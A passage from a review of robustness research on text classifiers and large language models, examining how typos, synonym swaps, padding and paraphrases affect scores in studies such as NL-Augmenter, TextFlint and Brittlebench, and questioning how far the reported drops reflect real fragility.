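| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, tighter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
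| Restaurant and business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Some of the lost successes may have been genuine, because tighter limits also exclude many good synonyms and leave the search fewer candidates. But most of the original successes depended on swaps that people did not accept as keeping the meaning, so the original success rate greatly overstated how easily a real synonym could fool BERT. Some genuine failures remained under the tighter limits. For example, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's answer from negative to positive.

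Loose limits can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's developers reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the tight ones), though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

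Grammar is a weaker guide to validity than meaning. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's, including kinds of error that people almost never make. But in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), word substitutions made by people also increased the number of grammatical errors in 34.7% of reviews, compared with 22.4% for a PSO-type attack. The lower figure does not prove that the labels are still valid, since the "terrible" review is grammatical.

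The same problem arises when large language models grade text. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used nlpaug to alter students' short science answers and asked the model Qwen 2.5-72B to grade them. Synonym swaps reduced its agreement with the human grades more than typos or scanning errors did. In two failures they examined, the model rejected an answer after a swap had changed its meaning or broken its grammar. A science answer often depends on one technical term, and a grader should mark the answer down if a swap makes that term wrong. Two cases are too few to show how much of the drop in agreement came from such changes, but the drop alone is poor evidence that the grader is fragile.

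### Keeping the answer and keeping the message

In checks published in 2026, Brittlebench found that almost all word-level changes preserved the text's meaning, while perturber found that about a quarter changed it.

Romanou and colleagues focused on the four changes they thought most likely to do damage: typos, merged words, split words, and the deletion of common words such as "of". They used GPT-5 to compare 100 altered questions with their originals for each change on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, and to judge whether the altered questions met Brittlebench's standard for label preservation. GPT-5 found five failures in 2,400 pairs, which the paper reports as 99.8% preserved.

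The failures involved small words with a logical role. Splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make it unclear how two quantities are related. Brittlebench already keeps its typo function from changing equations, which removes one source of changed answers.

Three expert annotators also judged 35 pairs for each combination, or 840 in all. Their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 passed nearly everything, most of the disagreements were presumably pairs that the annotators flagged and GPT-5 did not, so the annotators' failure rate may have been closer to 6% than to 0.2%. Even 6% would be far below the 44% that Huang and colleagues found among failures caused by word swaps.

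For perturber, Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. Formatting changes scored 1.00, meaning that the judge accepted every pair. The 15 word-level functions, which include typos, synonyms and confusions such as "their" for "there", averaged 0.74. All the transformations that the catalogue counts as robustness tests averaged 0.67. Transformations that deliberately change the content, such as those that add hidden instructions, scored 0.15, so the judge's scores at least separated the two groups.

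Much of the disagreement arises because the judges were given different questions. GPT-5 judged whether the same answer was still correct, while Llama judged whether the message was the same. If a tester adds "I'm really eager to know" to a question about the capital of France, the answer is still Paris, but the message now also expresses the writer's feelings. Tran says Llama reasonably treats such additions as changing the message. They lower perturber's average, although they would pass Brittlebench's criterion.

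A transformation can also keep a text's meaning but change its correct label. In a hypothetical example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, and replacing "why" with "wherefore" may change the correct label.

The first criterion is the right one for a benchmark with an answer key, because only the key has to remain correct. The second suits tasks where tone and detail affect what counts as a good response, such as replying to a customer. NL-Augmenter's hand-assigned meaning tags are closer to the second, so a transformation tagged "possibly-changed" may still be suitable for a multiple-choice test.

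The different questions probably don't explain the whole gap, since the studies also used different transformations, texts and judges. Perturber's evidence is also limited, because its scores come from only six input texts, and Tran describes the scores as a demonstration of the method. The JSON schema family scored low largely because only one or two of the inputs were JSON. The judge could also be too lenient. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which can't be a request for the name of a city.

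### Why perturber also measures edit distance

A transformation can get a high same-meaning score from the judge just by changing very little, such as one comma per page. Tran therefore also measures how much the text changed, using edit distance, which is the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. The median was 0.13 for changes to characters and as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model.

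Embedding similarity would be less useful here than edit distance because it measures roughly what the judge measures. Across perturber's pairs, its rank correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. For edit distance, the correlation was −0.37. Tran calls the two measures nearly independent, which overstates their independence, since the judge was somewhat less likely to accept texts that had changed more. But edit distance adds information that the judge's verdict lacks, because it measures how much the text changed without estimating meaning. It cannot show that the verdict was correct, because "powerful" is several edits away from both "terrible" and "strong".

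Romanou and colleagues also report an average embedding similarity of 0.962 between original and altered questions. This adds little to their main check, since changing one word has little effect on the score.

### Text that people struggle to read

A question can keep its correct answer and still be hard to read. By default, Brittlebench's typo function gives each word and each character a 0.5 probability of being altered. A mild result might be "Whuvh gas do plwbtd abdotn from tje air?" (an invented example). The answer is still carbon dioxide, but a reader has to work out "plants" and "absorb" from the context, and some may give up.

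In Brittlebench's meaning check, GPT-5 and the annotators saw each original beside its altered version, so they knew what every garbled word was meant to be. The check therefore doesn't measure how hard the altered questions were to read for the tested models, which didn't see the originals. Readability matters in word-swap tests too. Some workers in the AEON study said they could not understand the odd grammar of certain texts, and one altered review praised a relationship as "costly of our respect", where the original had "worthy".

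The best comparison is therefore a human score on the same altered items, from people who have not seen the originals. If people's accuracy falls as well, part of the model's drop comes from changed answers or unreadable text. Writing *M* for the model's accuracy and *H* for people's, the part of the drop that is specific to the model is roughly

$$(M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{perturbed}}) - (H_{\text{clean}} - H_{\text{perturbed}}).$$

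Suppose typos reduce a model's accuracy from 94% to 82% and people's from 96% to 88%. The model's accuracy drops 12 points, only 4 more than people's. A tester could also discard the altered items that most people get wrong and score the model on the rest.

People make mistakes even on ordinary text, so their accuracy on altered text needs to be compared with their accuracy on the originals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) makes this comparison for word-based attacks by having participants classify both kinds of text. Significantly lower accuracy on the altered texts indicates that many of them no longer fit their labels. The study separately measures whether participants suspect that a text has been altered, because an odd-looking sentence may still have an obvious label.

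*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) presents an attack that uses BERT to choose replacement words. For each of two tasks, three annotators classified a shuffled mix of 100 original and 100 altered texts. They gave the original label to 85% of the altered film reviews and 70% of the altered inference pairs. The paper attributes the lower score for inference to the many words that the two sentences in a pair share, since changing a shared word can hide the connection between them. Because people made this many errors, it would be unfair to expect a model to score perfectly on the altered texts.

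*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares how people and prompted language models respond to the same changes in the instructions for classification tasks. Typos and a reversed order of labels changed people's answers less than the models', while different labels or label formats had a marked effect on both. The smaller effect of typos on people is good evidence that the models' sensitivity to typos is not just due to unreadable instructions. The effect of labels on both groups suggests that testers should not treat every change of answer under new label names as a fault peculiar to models. The typos were in the instructions, so the study does not show how people would cope with typos throughout a benchmark's questions.

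People can do better or worse at a task than researchers assume. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues found that people, like language models, ignored instructions that were irrelevant to the task and did it well. The common belief was that people would do badly with such instructions, so researchers had taken the models' success as a sign that models did not process prompts as people do.

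Human scores are harder to obtain for the benchmarks now used with large language models. Most people would do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even without typos, so their scores could not show whether typos had made the questions unreadable. A tester would need to recruit specialists, or could measure readability by asking ordinary readers to write out the original wording from the altered text, which doesn't require knowing the answers.

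## Experiments on fine-tuned classifiers

In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole and colleagues tested each of four fine-tuned classifiers with about 50 of the library's 117 transformations and found what they call "quasi-systematic" score drops. The classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, so the results describe that generation of models and not the large language models that followed.

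Two of the classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, one from single sentences (the SST-2 dataset) and one from full-length reviews (IMDB). A third judged whether two questions were duplicates (QQP). The fourth judged how two sentences were logically related, a task called natural language inference (MNLI). For each dataset, Dhole and colleagues chose the most downloaded large model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These were RoBERTa-base for SST-2 and IMDB, BERT-base for QQP and RoBERTa-large for MNLI.

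They applied each transformation to a random 20% of the validation set, the labelled examples that developers hold back from training. In QQP and MNLI they changed only the first text of each pair, which affects what the test measures. If a function adds typos to one of two nearly identical questions, the model has to cope with both the typos and the weaker match between the questions.

### The size of the drops

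The table gives the average score drop in percentage points for several kinds of change and, in brackets, the number of transformations included in each average.

| Kind of change | SST-2 | IMDB | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 16.5 (2) | 26 (2) | 12.5 (2) | 31 (1) |
| Morphology (word forms) | 25.5 (2) | 4.5 (2) | 21.5 (2) | 28.5 (2) |
| Words | 5.8 (30) | 2.4 (25) | 5 (30) | 4.4 (30) |
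| Syntax | 8 (1) | 0 (1) | 7 (1) | 15 (1) |
| Word order | 1.5 (2) | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 2 (2) |
| All text-classification runs | 9.3 (52) | 5.7 (43) | 6.2 (52) | 8.3 (49) |

Changes to characters reduced accuracy far more than changes to words. Replacing letters with look-alikes was among the most harmful, cutting accuracy from 94% to 56% on SST-2, from 92% to 69% on QQP and from 91% to 47% on MNLI. Dhole and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow set of characters the models had seen in training, and suggest that scanned text might cause similar failures.

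The paper reports score variation in percentage points, although it defines it as a "percentage of performance drop", which sounds like a relative drop. The entries that match the look-alike run are 38, 23 and 44, exactly what subtracting the scores gives. The relative drops would be 40%, 25% and 48%, so a reader who takes the reported figures as relative drops will underestimate how much performance fell.

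### What "quasi-systematic" means

*NL-Augmenter* reports its results in eleven tables, each grouping the runs by a different tag, such as the purpose of the transformation or the linguistic level it works on. Of the 288 average score changes in these tables, 258 are negative, 29 are zero and one is positive. "Quasi-systematic" is a fair description of the direction of the changes, but not of their size, which varies from half a point to more than 40.

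The same 50 or so runs per model appear in every table, so the 258 negative entries are not 258 separate findings. Most entries are averages over several transformations, and a negative average can include transformations that had no effect.

Many of the zeros are weak evidence of robustness. In 15 of the 29, the transformation changed less than a third of the examples, so the model saw mostly unchanged text. Eight of those 15 seem to come from a single transformation that appears under two task tags. It changed only 1% of the SST-2 sentences and at most 4% of the examples in QQP and MNLI. Another transformation changed 2% of the SST-2 sentences and also did not change the score.

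Other zero drops in score are better evidence of robustness. The one syntactic transformation changed every IMDB review without lowering the score, but it lowered the MNLI model's score by 15 points. This difference makes sense because a long review usually contains many words that reveal the writer's opinion whatever order they come in, while an inference task can depend on who did what to whom.

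Accuracy rose in only one case, by one point, with look-alike letters on IMDB. Four transformations tagged as always making text harder to read lowered the model's accuracy on IMDB by 40 points on average, despite the length of the reviews.

### Averages that rest on one or two runs

The 31-point drop for character changes on MNLI comes from one transformation, while the 4.4-point drop for word changes comes from 30. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but a different character transformation could have produced a much larger or smaller drop.

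The morphology figures are weaker still, because they seem to have little to do with word forms. *NL-Augmenter* gives separate results for a transformation that replaces words with phonetic spellings. It lowered scores by 13 points on SST-2, 20 on QQP and 13 on MNLI. Averaging these drops with those for look-alike letters gives 25.5, 21.5 and 28.5, the same as the three morphology averages. The transformation rates match too. The two "morphological" transformations were therefore almost certainly look-alike letters and phonetic spelling, so the figures provide no evidence about the effect of changing "pizzas" to "pizza".

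One entry for SST-2 shows a drop of 94 points, from a clean accuracy of 94% to zero, at a transformation rate of 0. If the transformation changed nothing, the score should not have changed. The same transformation lowered accuracy by 4 points on QQP and 1 on IMDB, and did not lower it on MNLI. The most likely explanation is that the SST-2 run failed and the software recorded a score of zero.

That failed run also raises the average drop over all SST-2 runs from 7.6 points to 9.3. It must have used a transformation meant for augmentation, because no other group's SST-2 drops add up to enough to include a 94-point drop. Without it, the augmentation group's average drop falls from 13.3 points to 9.0, close to the 9.4 for transformations meant for robustness testing, so the augmentation group no longer looks harder on SST-2.

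Some of the transformation rates are also doubtful. The look-alike run has a recorded rate of 0.5 on MNLI. If half the texts were unchanged, the model should have kept its original answers on them. It originally got 91 of every 100 examples right, so it should have got at least 41 of the 50 unchanged examples right. It got 47 of every 100 right after the transformation, which leaves at most 6 right answers among the 50 changed examples, or 12%. Random guessing among three labels would get about 33%. Either the recorded rate is wrong or it measures something other than the share of texts that changed.

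The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, so a 20% sample contains about 174, and one percentage point corresponds to fewer than two sentences. A drop of 1 or 2 points in a single run could therefore easily disappear with a different sample.

### Why meaning-preserving changes did more damage

On all four datasets, *NL-Augmenter* found that transformations that always keep the meaning were harder for models than those that may change it, contrary to what one would expect.

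| Tag for meaning | SST-2 | IMDB | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always preserved | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Possibly changed | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The failed run does not explain this, because it has a different tag ("always-added"). The recorded transformation rates do not explain it either, because the transformations in the second row changed more of the texts.

Dhole and colleagues point to inconsistent tags and noise in the transformations, and suggest that the models may also rely on shortcuts, associating common words and phrases with a label without processing the sentence's meaning. A change that keeps the meaning but removes a familiar phrase would then hurt performance more than one that changes the meaning but keeps the phrase.

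The tables suggest a further explanation, which is that preserving a text's meaning is different from keeping it readable. A simple cipher preserves the meaning, since someone who knows the cipher can recover every word, but it gives the model an unfamiliar string of characters. Replacing an adjective with a loose synonym may change the meaning slightly but still leave an ordinary sentence.

On IMDB, the score drops from the four transformations that always impair readability add up to about 160 points. The drops from all 18 "possibly changed" transformations total 27 points and those from the 19 "always preserved" ones total 188, so most of the 160 points must come from the "always preserved" group. If all four transformations are in that group, its other 15 lowered the score by an average of 1.9 points, close to the 1.5 for "possibly changed". On SST-2, the same calculation reduces the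 "always preserved" average from 9.8 to 6.3 points, compared with 5.5 for "possibly changed".

So a few transformations that garble the text may produce much of the surprising result. This doesn't rule out shortcuts, but the comparison is poor evidence for them because the two groups differ in more than meaning. Readability is more clearly related to the scores. Transformations that always preserve it lower scores by between 2.3 and 5.5 points on average, while those that always impair it lower them by between 17 and 40.

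Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the time to test every transformation, that an analysis covering so many "can only be shallow", and that each one needs a separate study. They want future work to check that different annotators assign the same tags. They also note that the experiment only detects possible weaknesses and does not show that the transformations can help fix them.

### Several models on the same tasks

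*NL-Augmenter* tested a different model on each dataset. RoBERTa-large had the biggest performance drops for character changes, but it was also the only model tested on natural language inference, so the cause could be the model or the task. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, avoided this problem by testing four models on the same five tasks. They also trained each model five times and found no statistically significant differences between training runs.

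BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet split text into tokens. The fourth model, ELMo, is older and smaller and builds its representation of each word from the word's letters. The table shows how many points each model lost on average when a text contained one character-level change.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions by type | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Judging sentiment | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
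| Finding names | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Answering questions | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

ELMo's score fell the least on every task. On clean questions it scored 84.8 to RoBERTa's 93.1, but with one extra letter in a word it scored 80.4 to RoBERTa's 79.2. This supports the idea that typos lower scores partly by breaking a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. ELMo also differs from the other models in size and design, so the result isn't proof.

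ELMo was not more robust in general. When Moradi and Samwald changed the order of a few neighbouring words in each question, ELMo's score fell by 22 points, BERT's by 16 and XLNet's by 9. XLNet learns during pretraining to predict words in many orders, which may explain its advantage. A single robustness score for each model would not have shown either result.

Most of the drop came from the first character change. BERT lost 15.8 points on the question task with one change per text and 18.3 with up to four. If every typo had the same independent chance of making an answer wrong, four would cause a much larger drop. Perhaps a limited group of fragile examples causes most of the errors. Many texts may also have received fewer than four changes, since four was only the maximum.

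### Typos, misspellings and synonyms

Common misspellings did more harm than random typing errors. In Moradi and Samwald's experiments, BERT's score on the question task fell from 90.4 to 58.4 when the function inserted misspellings from a Wikipedia list. Random insertions, deletions, swaps and similar slips left it between 76 and 79.

*TextFlint* reports a similar result for finding names in news stories. The average score of ten models fell from 91.8 to 82.7 when the names contained typos, and from 91.3 to 77.7 when the text contained typical spelling errors. The comparison is loose because the typo function changes only names. Still, both studies suggest that a test with random typos can underestimate the effect of misspellings.

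Results for synonym swaps vary more across studies. In *TextFlint*, they lowered the average accuracy of eight models on MNLI from 87.2% to 80.7%. RoBERTa-large lost 5.4 points, close to the 4.4 points that the same kind of model lost under the 30 word-level transformations of *NL-Augmenter*. But in Moradi and Samwald's experiments, RoBERTa lost about 20 points on both sentiment and question classification when words were replaced with synonyms.

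Some of that difference probably comes from the tests. One of Moradi and Samwald's examples changes "What precious stone is a form of pure carbon?" to "What valued rock is a form of pure carbon?", which replaces two words in a short question. They also scored the models on 200 altered examples per dataset and compared the result with the score on the whole test set. The 200 examples may have been harder than average even before the changes.

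The experiments used few texts because three annotators had to read the outputs of the synonym, deletion and negation functions, which took about a minute per text. They corrected labels where necessary and discarded texts that no longer made sense. In a separate study with 20 participants, only 39% of the outputs of these functions and the word-order function were meaningful and still matched their original label. Another 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

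The participants accepted 94% of the texts with character changes, repeated words or changed verb forms, though, like Brittlebench's annotators, they also saw the originals. The word-order results call for particular caution because Moradi and Samwald classed the word-order function as risky in the participant study but did not filter its output before testing the models.

### A few words at the end of a sentence

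Changes that leave every original word intact can cause larger drops in performance than typos. In the paper *NATURE*, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues tested models for voice assistants, which must identify the user's intent, such as playing music, and label the parts of the request, such as the name of a playlist. They used three datasets and ten functions that imitate features of speech by adding filler words, substituting synonyms or replacing a word with one that sounds similar. Each function makes one change per request.

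The main score counts a request as correct only if the intent and every label are right, since an assistant needs all of them to carry out the command. With one randomly chosen function applied to each request, the average score of a BERT-based model fell from 80.6% to 59.0%. The score fell to 28.9% in a second test, closer to a worst case, which used the function that made another BERT classifier least confident about each request.

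Adding a phrase such as "if you can" or "please and thank you" to the end of a request lowered the BERT-based model's average score over the three datasets from 80.6% to 40.3%. This is the paper's headline drop of "up to 40%", measured in percentage points. On one of the datasets, SNIPS, the score fell further, from 87.9% to 13.1%.

The model's accuracy at identifying users' intent in SNIPS fell only from 98.3% to 97.7%, so nearly all the new failures came from labelling the parts of the request. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the position of words. A request such as "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" ends with the name of a playlist, and a model that has learned to label words in that position as a name may treat an added "if you can" as part of the name.

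Adding or removing final punctuation with the CheckList tool lowered the average score even more, to 26.6%. CheckList's typos lowered it to 49.9%, while its contractions, such as "don't" for "do not", barely affected it. These results can't easily be explained by changes in meaning, because a full stop or a polite phrase doesn't change the request.

The synonym results are less convincing. In one of the paper's examples, the function turns "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" into "add prior to sxsw fresh playlist", which no longer mentions a tune. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels of 120 altered requests. They found the intent label reasonable in 86% to 89% of cases, compared with about 97.5% for unaltered requests. They found the labels for the parts of the request reasonable almost as often as in the originals.

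All four studies found that most changes lower scores, but they don't support one ranking of changes from mild to severe. Typos did more harm than most word-level changes in *NL-Augmenter*, but less harm than synonyms in some of Moradi and Samwald's tests. For voice assistants, a missing full stop could do more harm than either. The ranking depends on which features of the text the model uses for its task and on how strict the score is.

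### The largest drops

*TextFlint* reports the largest experiment of this period, with 95 models, 12 tasks and more than 67,000 evaluations. According to its abstract, BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on some tasks. The transformations behind the biggest drops do not justify the introduction's conclusion that most of the models are "almost unusable in real scenarios".

In one task, a model reads a restaurant review and judges the writer's opinion of a particular item. A transformation called RevTgt reverses that opinion, for instance by changing "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", so the correct answer for the burgers changes from positive to negative. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 86.8% to 31.2%, and the basic BERT model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.2%. This failure is serious because the models probably relied on the overall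 tone of the review or on the opinion of the fries. But RevTgt is a directional test and doesn't measure how the models would cope with typos or rewording.

Ordinary variation had smaller effects. Moving the answer within a passage lowered reading-comprehension scores by about one point, and joining several sentences lowered scores for finding names by less than two points. A comparison of TextFlint with NL-Augmenter should use results like these, along with those for typos and synonyms, and leave out the transformations that create a new problem for the model to solve.

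*TextFlint* also combined transformations. On MNLI, changing numbers in a way that required numerical reasoning reduced performance by 35.4 points, substituting synonyms reduced it by 6.5, and doing both reduced it by 37.7. The combined drop was smaller than the sum of the separate drops, as one would expect if some examples fail under each change on its own.

The paper highlights an apparent exception, a name-finding model called TENER, which results from a table with several rows in the wrong order. That table lists a drop of 20.2 points for TENER when names are replaced with unfamiliar ones, 11.0 with spelling errors, and 45.6 with both, which would mean that the two changes made each other much worse. An earlier table in the same paper gives TENER a drop of 35.7 points for unfamiliar names and assigns the 20.2-point drop to a different model, Pooled-Flair. The clean scores show that the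 earlier table is right. With the correct figure, TENER's separate drops add up to 46.7 points, slightly more than the combined drop.

Methods other than neural networks can also lose points on transformed text. One task in TextFlint is dividing Chinese text, which has no spaces, into words. When a transformation changed the numbers in the text, a simple program that looks for the longest match in a dictionary lost 3.7 points, and the neural model that scored highest on clean text lost 4.7.

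La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that robustness research in this period concentrated too much on small edits. A model may handle every synonym swap in "the movie was good" and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion. They propose testing models on texts produced by linguistic rules that can add, remove or rewrite words freely, as long as the result is still a valid example of the task. A model passes if its average performance on these texts is no more than a chosen margin below its original performance.

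The objection applies to much of the evidence above. *NL-Augmenter* classifies 49 SST-2 runs by linguistic level and tags only three of them as involving syntax or word order.

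## Experiments on large language models

With a large language model, a tester can change the prompt's instruction and layout as well as the question. The same instruction precedes every question in the benchmark, so changing it, even by a single typo, can lower the score more than changing one question.

### From HELM to PromptBench

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, applied the invariance test to prompted models. It limited the test to classification, question answering and document retrieval because it is hard to specify how the reference answer should change in longer generated text. For edits that change the correct answer, HELM used modified datasets that the original datasets' creators had written.

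A year later, Zhu and colleagues' PromptRobust used attacks designed for classifiers on the prompt itself, to find damaging changes that resemble typos, synonym choices and differences in style. The library *PromptBench* (2023) packaged seven such methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CheckList, so that other researchers could run them on new models.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a critique of legal benchmarks, puts the performance drops in PromptRobust at roughly 20% to 33%. These figures come from a search for prompts that lower performance, so they are closer to a worst case than results from random typos.

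### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. The revision reports larger drops, with a maximum of about 21%, compared with the 12% Tran cites from the earlier version. The figures below come from the revision.

Brittlebench covers eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two are HumanEval, which asks for working computer code, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The changes fall into four groups:

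- **Words:** typos, split or merged words, deleted common words, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- **Paraphrase:** a new version of the question by GPT-4o, which changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything it likes.

The table shows accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks without solved examples and the drop in percentage points for each group. The number in an open-weight model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

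| Model | Clean accuracy | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
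| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each drop is the largest in its group of changes, not the average. The word group contains six changes and the others three each, so it was more likely to include a damaging one. For Claude, the most damaging change was random runs of up to ten spaces, while typos lowered its score by 4.3 points.

Typos lowered the eight models' scores by between 4.3 and 9.3 points, a modest loss given that the typo function garbles about half the words in a question. BERT lost 16 points on Moradi and Samwald's question-classification task after one changed character, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

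The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated the averages on random resamples of the six benchmarks, the drop for word changes ranged from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude. These ranges overlap too much to establish that Claude is more robust to word changes.

GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which allows very little computation before it answers. Romanou and colleagues say that many evaluations use this setting to save computation, and they treat the results as a lower bound on what GPT-5 can do. Its clean score in this setting was lower than that of Qwen 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

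GPT-5's losses are oddly uniform. It lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding, even adding spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. The twelve drops may share one cause, such as how those runs were set up.

The headline figure of about 21% comes from putting quotation marks around the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model. This cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, and to 10.7% when the prompt also contained solved examples. Random guessing would get around 25% on most of these benchmarks. A model that scores well below this is probably failing to give a usable answer, since the scoring software accepts only a letter inside a particular pair of tags. The drop matters to a company whose software reads the model's output, but it isn't good evidence that quotation marks stop the model from understanding questions.

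On HumanEval, an open-ended benchmark, word-level changes reduced the score of Qwen 3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their code, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. HumanEval prompts contain the beginning of a program, so a split word may break code that the model is supposed to continue. Brittlebench checked label preservation only on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so the HumanEval drops shouldn't count as failures to understand a task until somebody checks those prompts too.

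On GSM8K, padding reduced Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Adding irrelevant context raised Llama's score by almost 12 points, so Llama was probably doing badly on the original prompt for reasons unrelated to maths.

### Why paraphrases do so little damage

Apart from GPT-5, no model lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrasing, and both Llama 3.1 models scored about 2 to 3 points higher on the reworded questions. In Deng and colleagues' grading experiment, paraphrasing the students' answers also had a negligible or slightly positive effect.

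Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may handle rewording well because it is common in their training data, while heavily garbled questions are rare. Or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier, either because it put them into more standard English or because language models handle text by other language models especially well. If GPT-4o did make them easier, the test would hide a weakness.

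Paraphrases written by people would help to distinguish the two explanations. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sun, Shaib and Wallace, in which human-written rewordings consistently lowered scores on MMLU and a second benchmark. This favours the second explanation only weakly, because people reworded the instructions, not the questions, and the models were older. GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points fits neither explanation.

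### Stronger and combined changes

Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of typos in each prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated. Extra spaces and line breaks made little difference in any quantity, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found a different pattern when it tested GPT-4o mini on MMLU. The model's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words contained a one-character typo, and to 68.8% when 75% did, so more than half of the total drop came from the first 5%. Perhaps some questions depend on a single word that is easily damaged. But 7 points is a large drop for one typo in twenty words, given that Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2 points on MMLU with Brittlebench's far heavier typos. Some other difference between the clean and altered runs could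 have contributed.

Real messages often have several faults at once, so Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions and gave them to Qwen 3 8B. The worst pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45%, much more than any single change did. The order of the two changes mattered, and the second change rarely offset the first. However, Qwen 3 8B is unusually fragile. Quotation marks alone lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points on average, so a more robust model might lose much less accuracy on the same pairs.

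### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, gives the model a chance to work out what a garbled question meant. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 using typos, deleted words and extra spaces. The changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%).

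The difference of 0.41 points is statistically significant because the test covered so many questions, but it has little practical value. It is about 15% of the original drop, not 17% as the paper reports. Reasoning helped Claude more by raising its accuracy on all questions than by reducing the drop caused by the changes.

Both measured drops may be smaller than the true ones, because Romanou and colleagues left out any question for which their software could not extract an answer. If typos sometimes caused Claude to answer in the wrong format, the comparison excluded those failures.

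To find out why reasoning helped so little, they had GPT-5 rate the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100. Altering the questions lowered the rating from 89 to about 87, and better-rated reasoning more often led to a correct answer. They conclude that reasoning helps only when the changes have not damaged the reasoning itself. The ratings are weak support for this, because GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer, so it could have given higher marks to reasoning that was heading towards that answer.

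*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a larger remaining drop with GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but typos that swap letters reduced this to 70%. On three other benchmarks, reasoning gave no consistent advantage. The test used only 100 examples per dataset, so its figures are imprecise, but a 20-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

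### Typos in twelve languages

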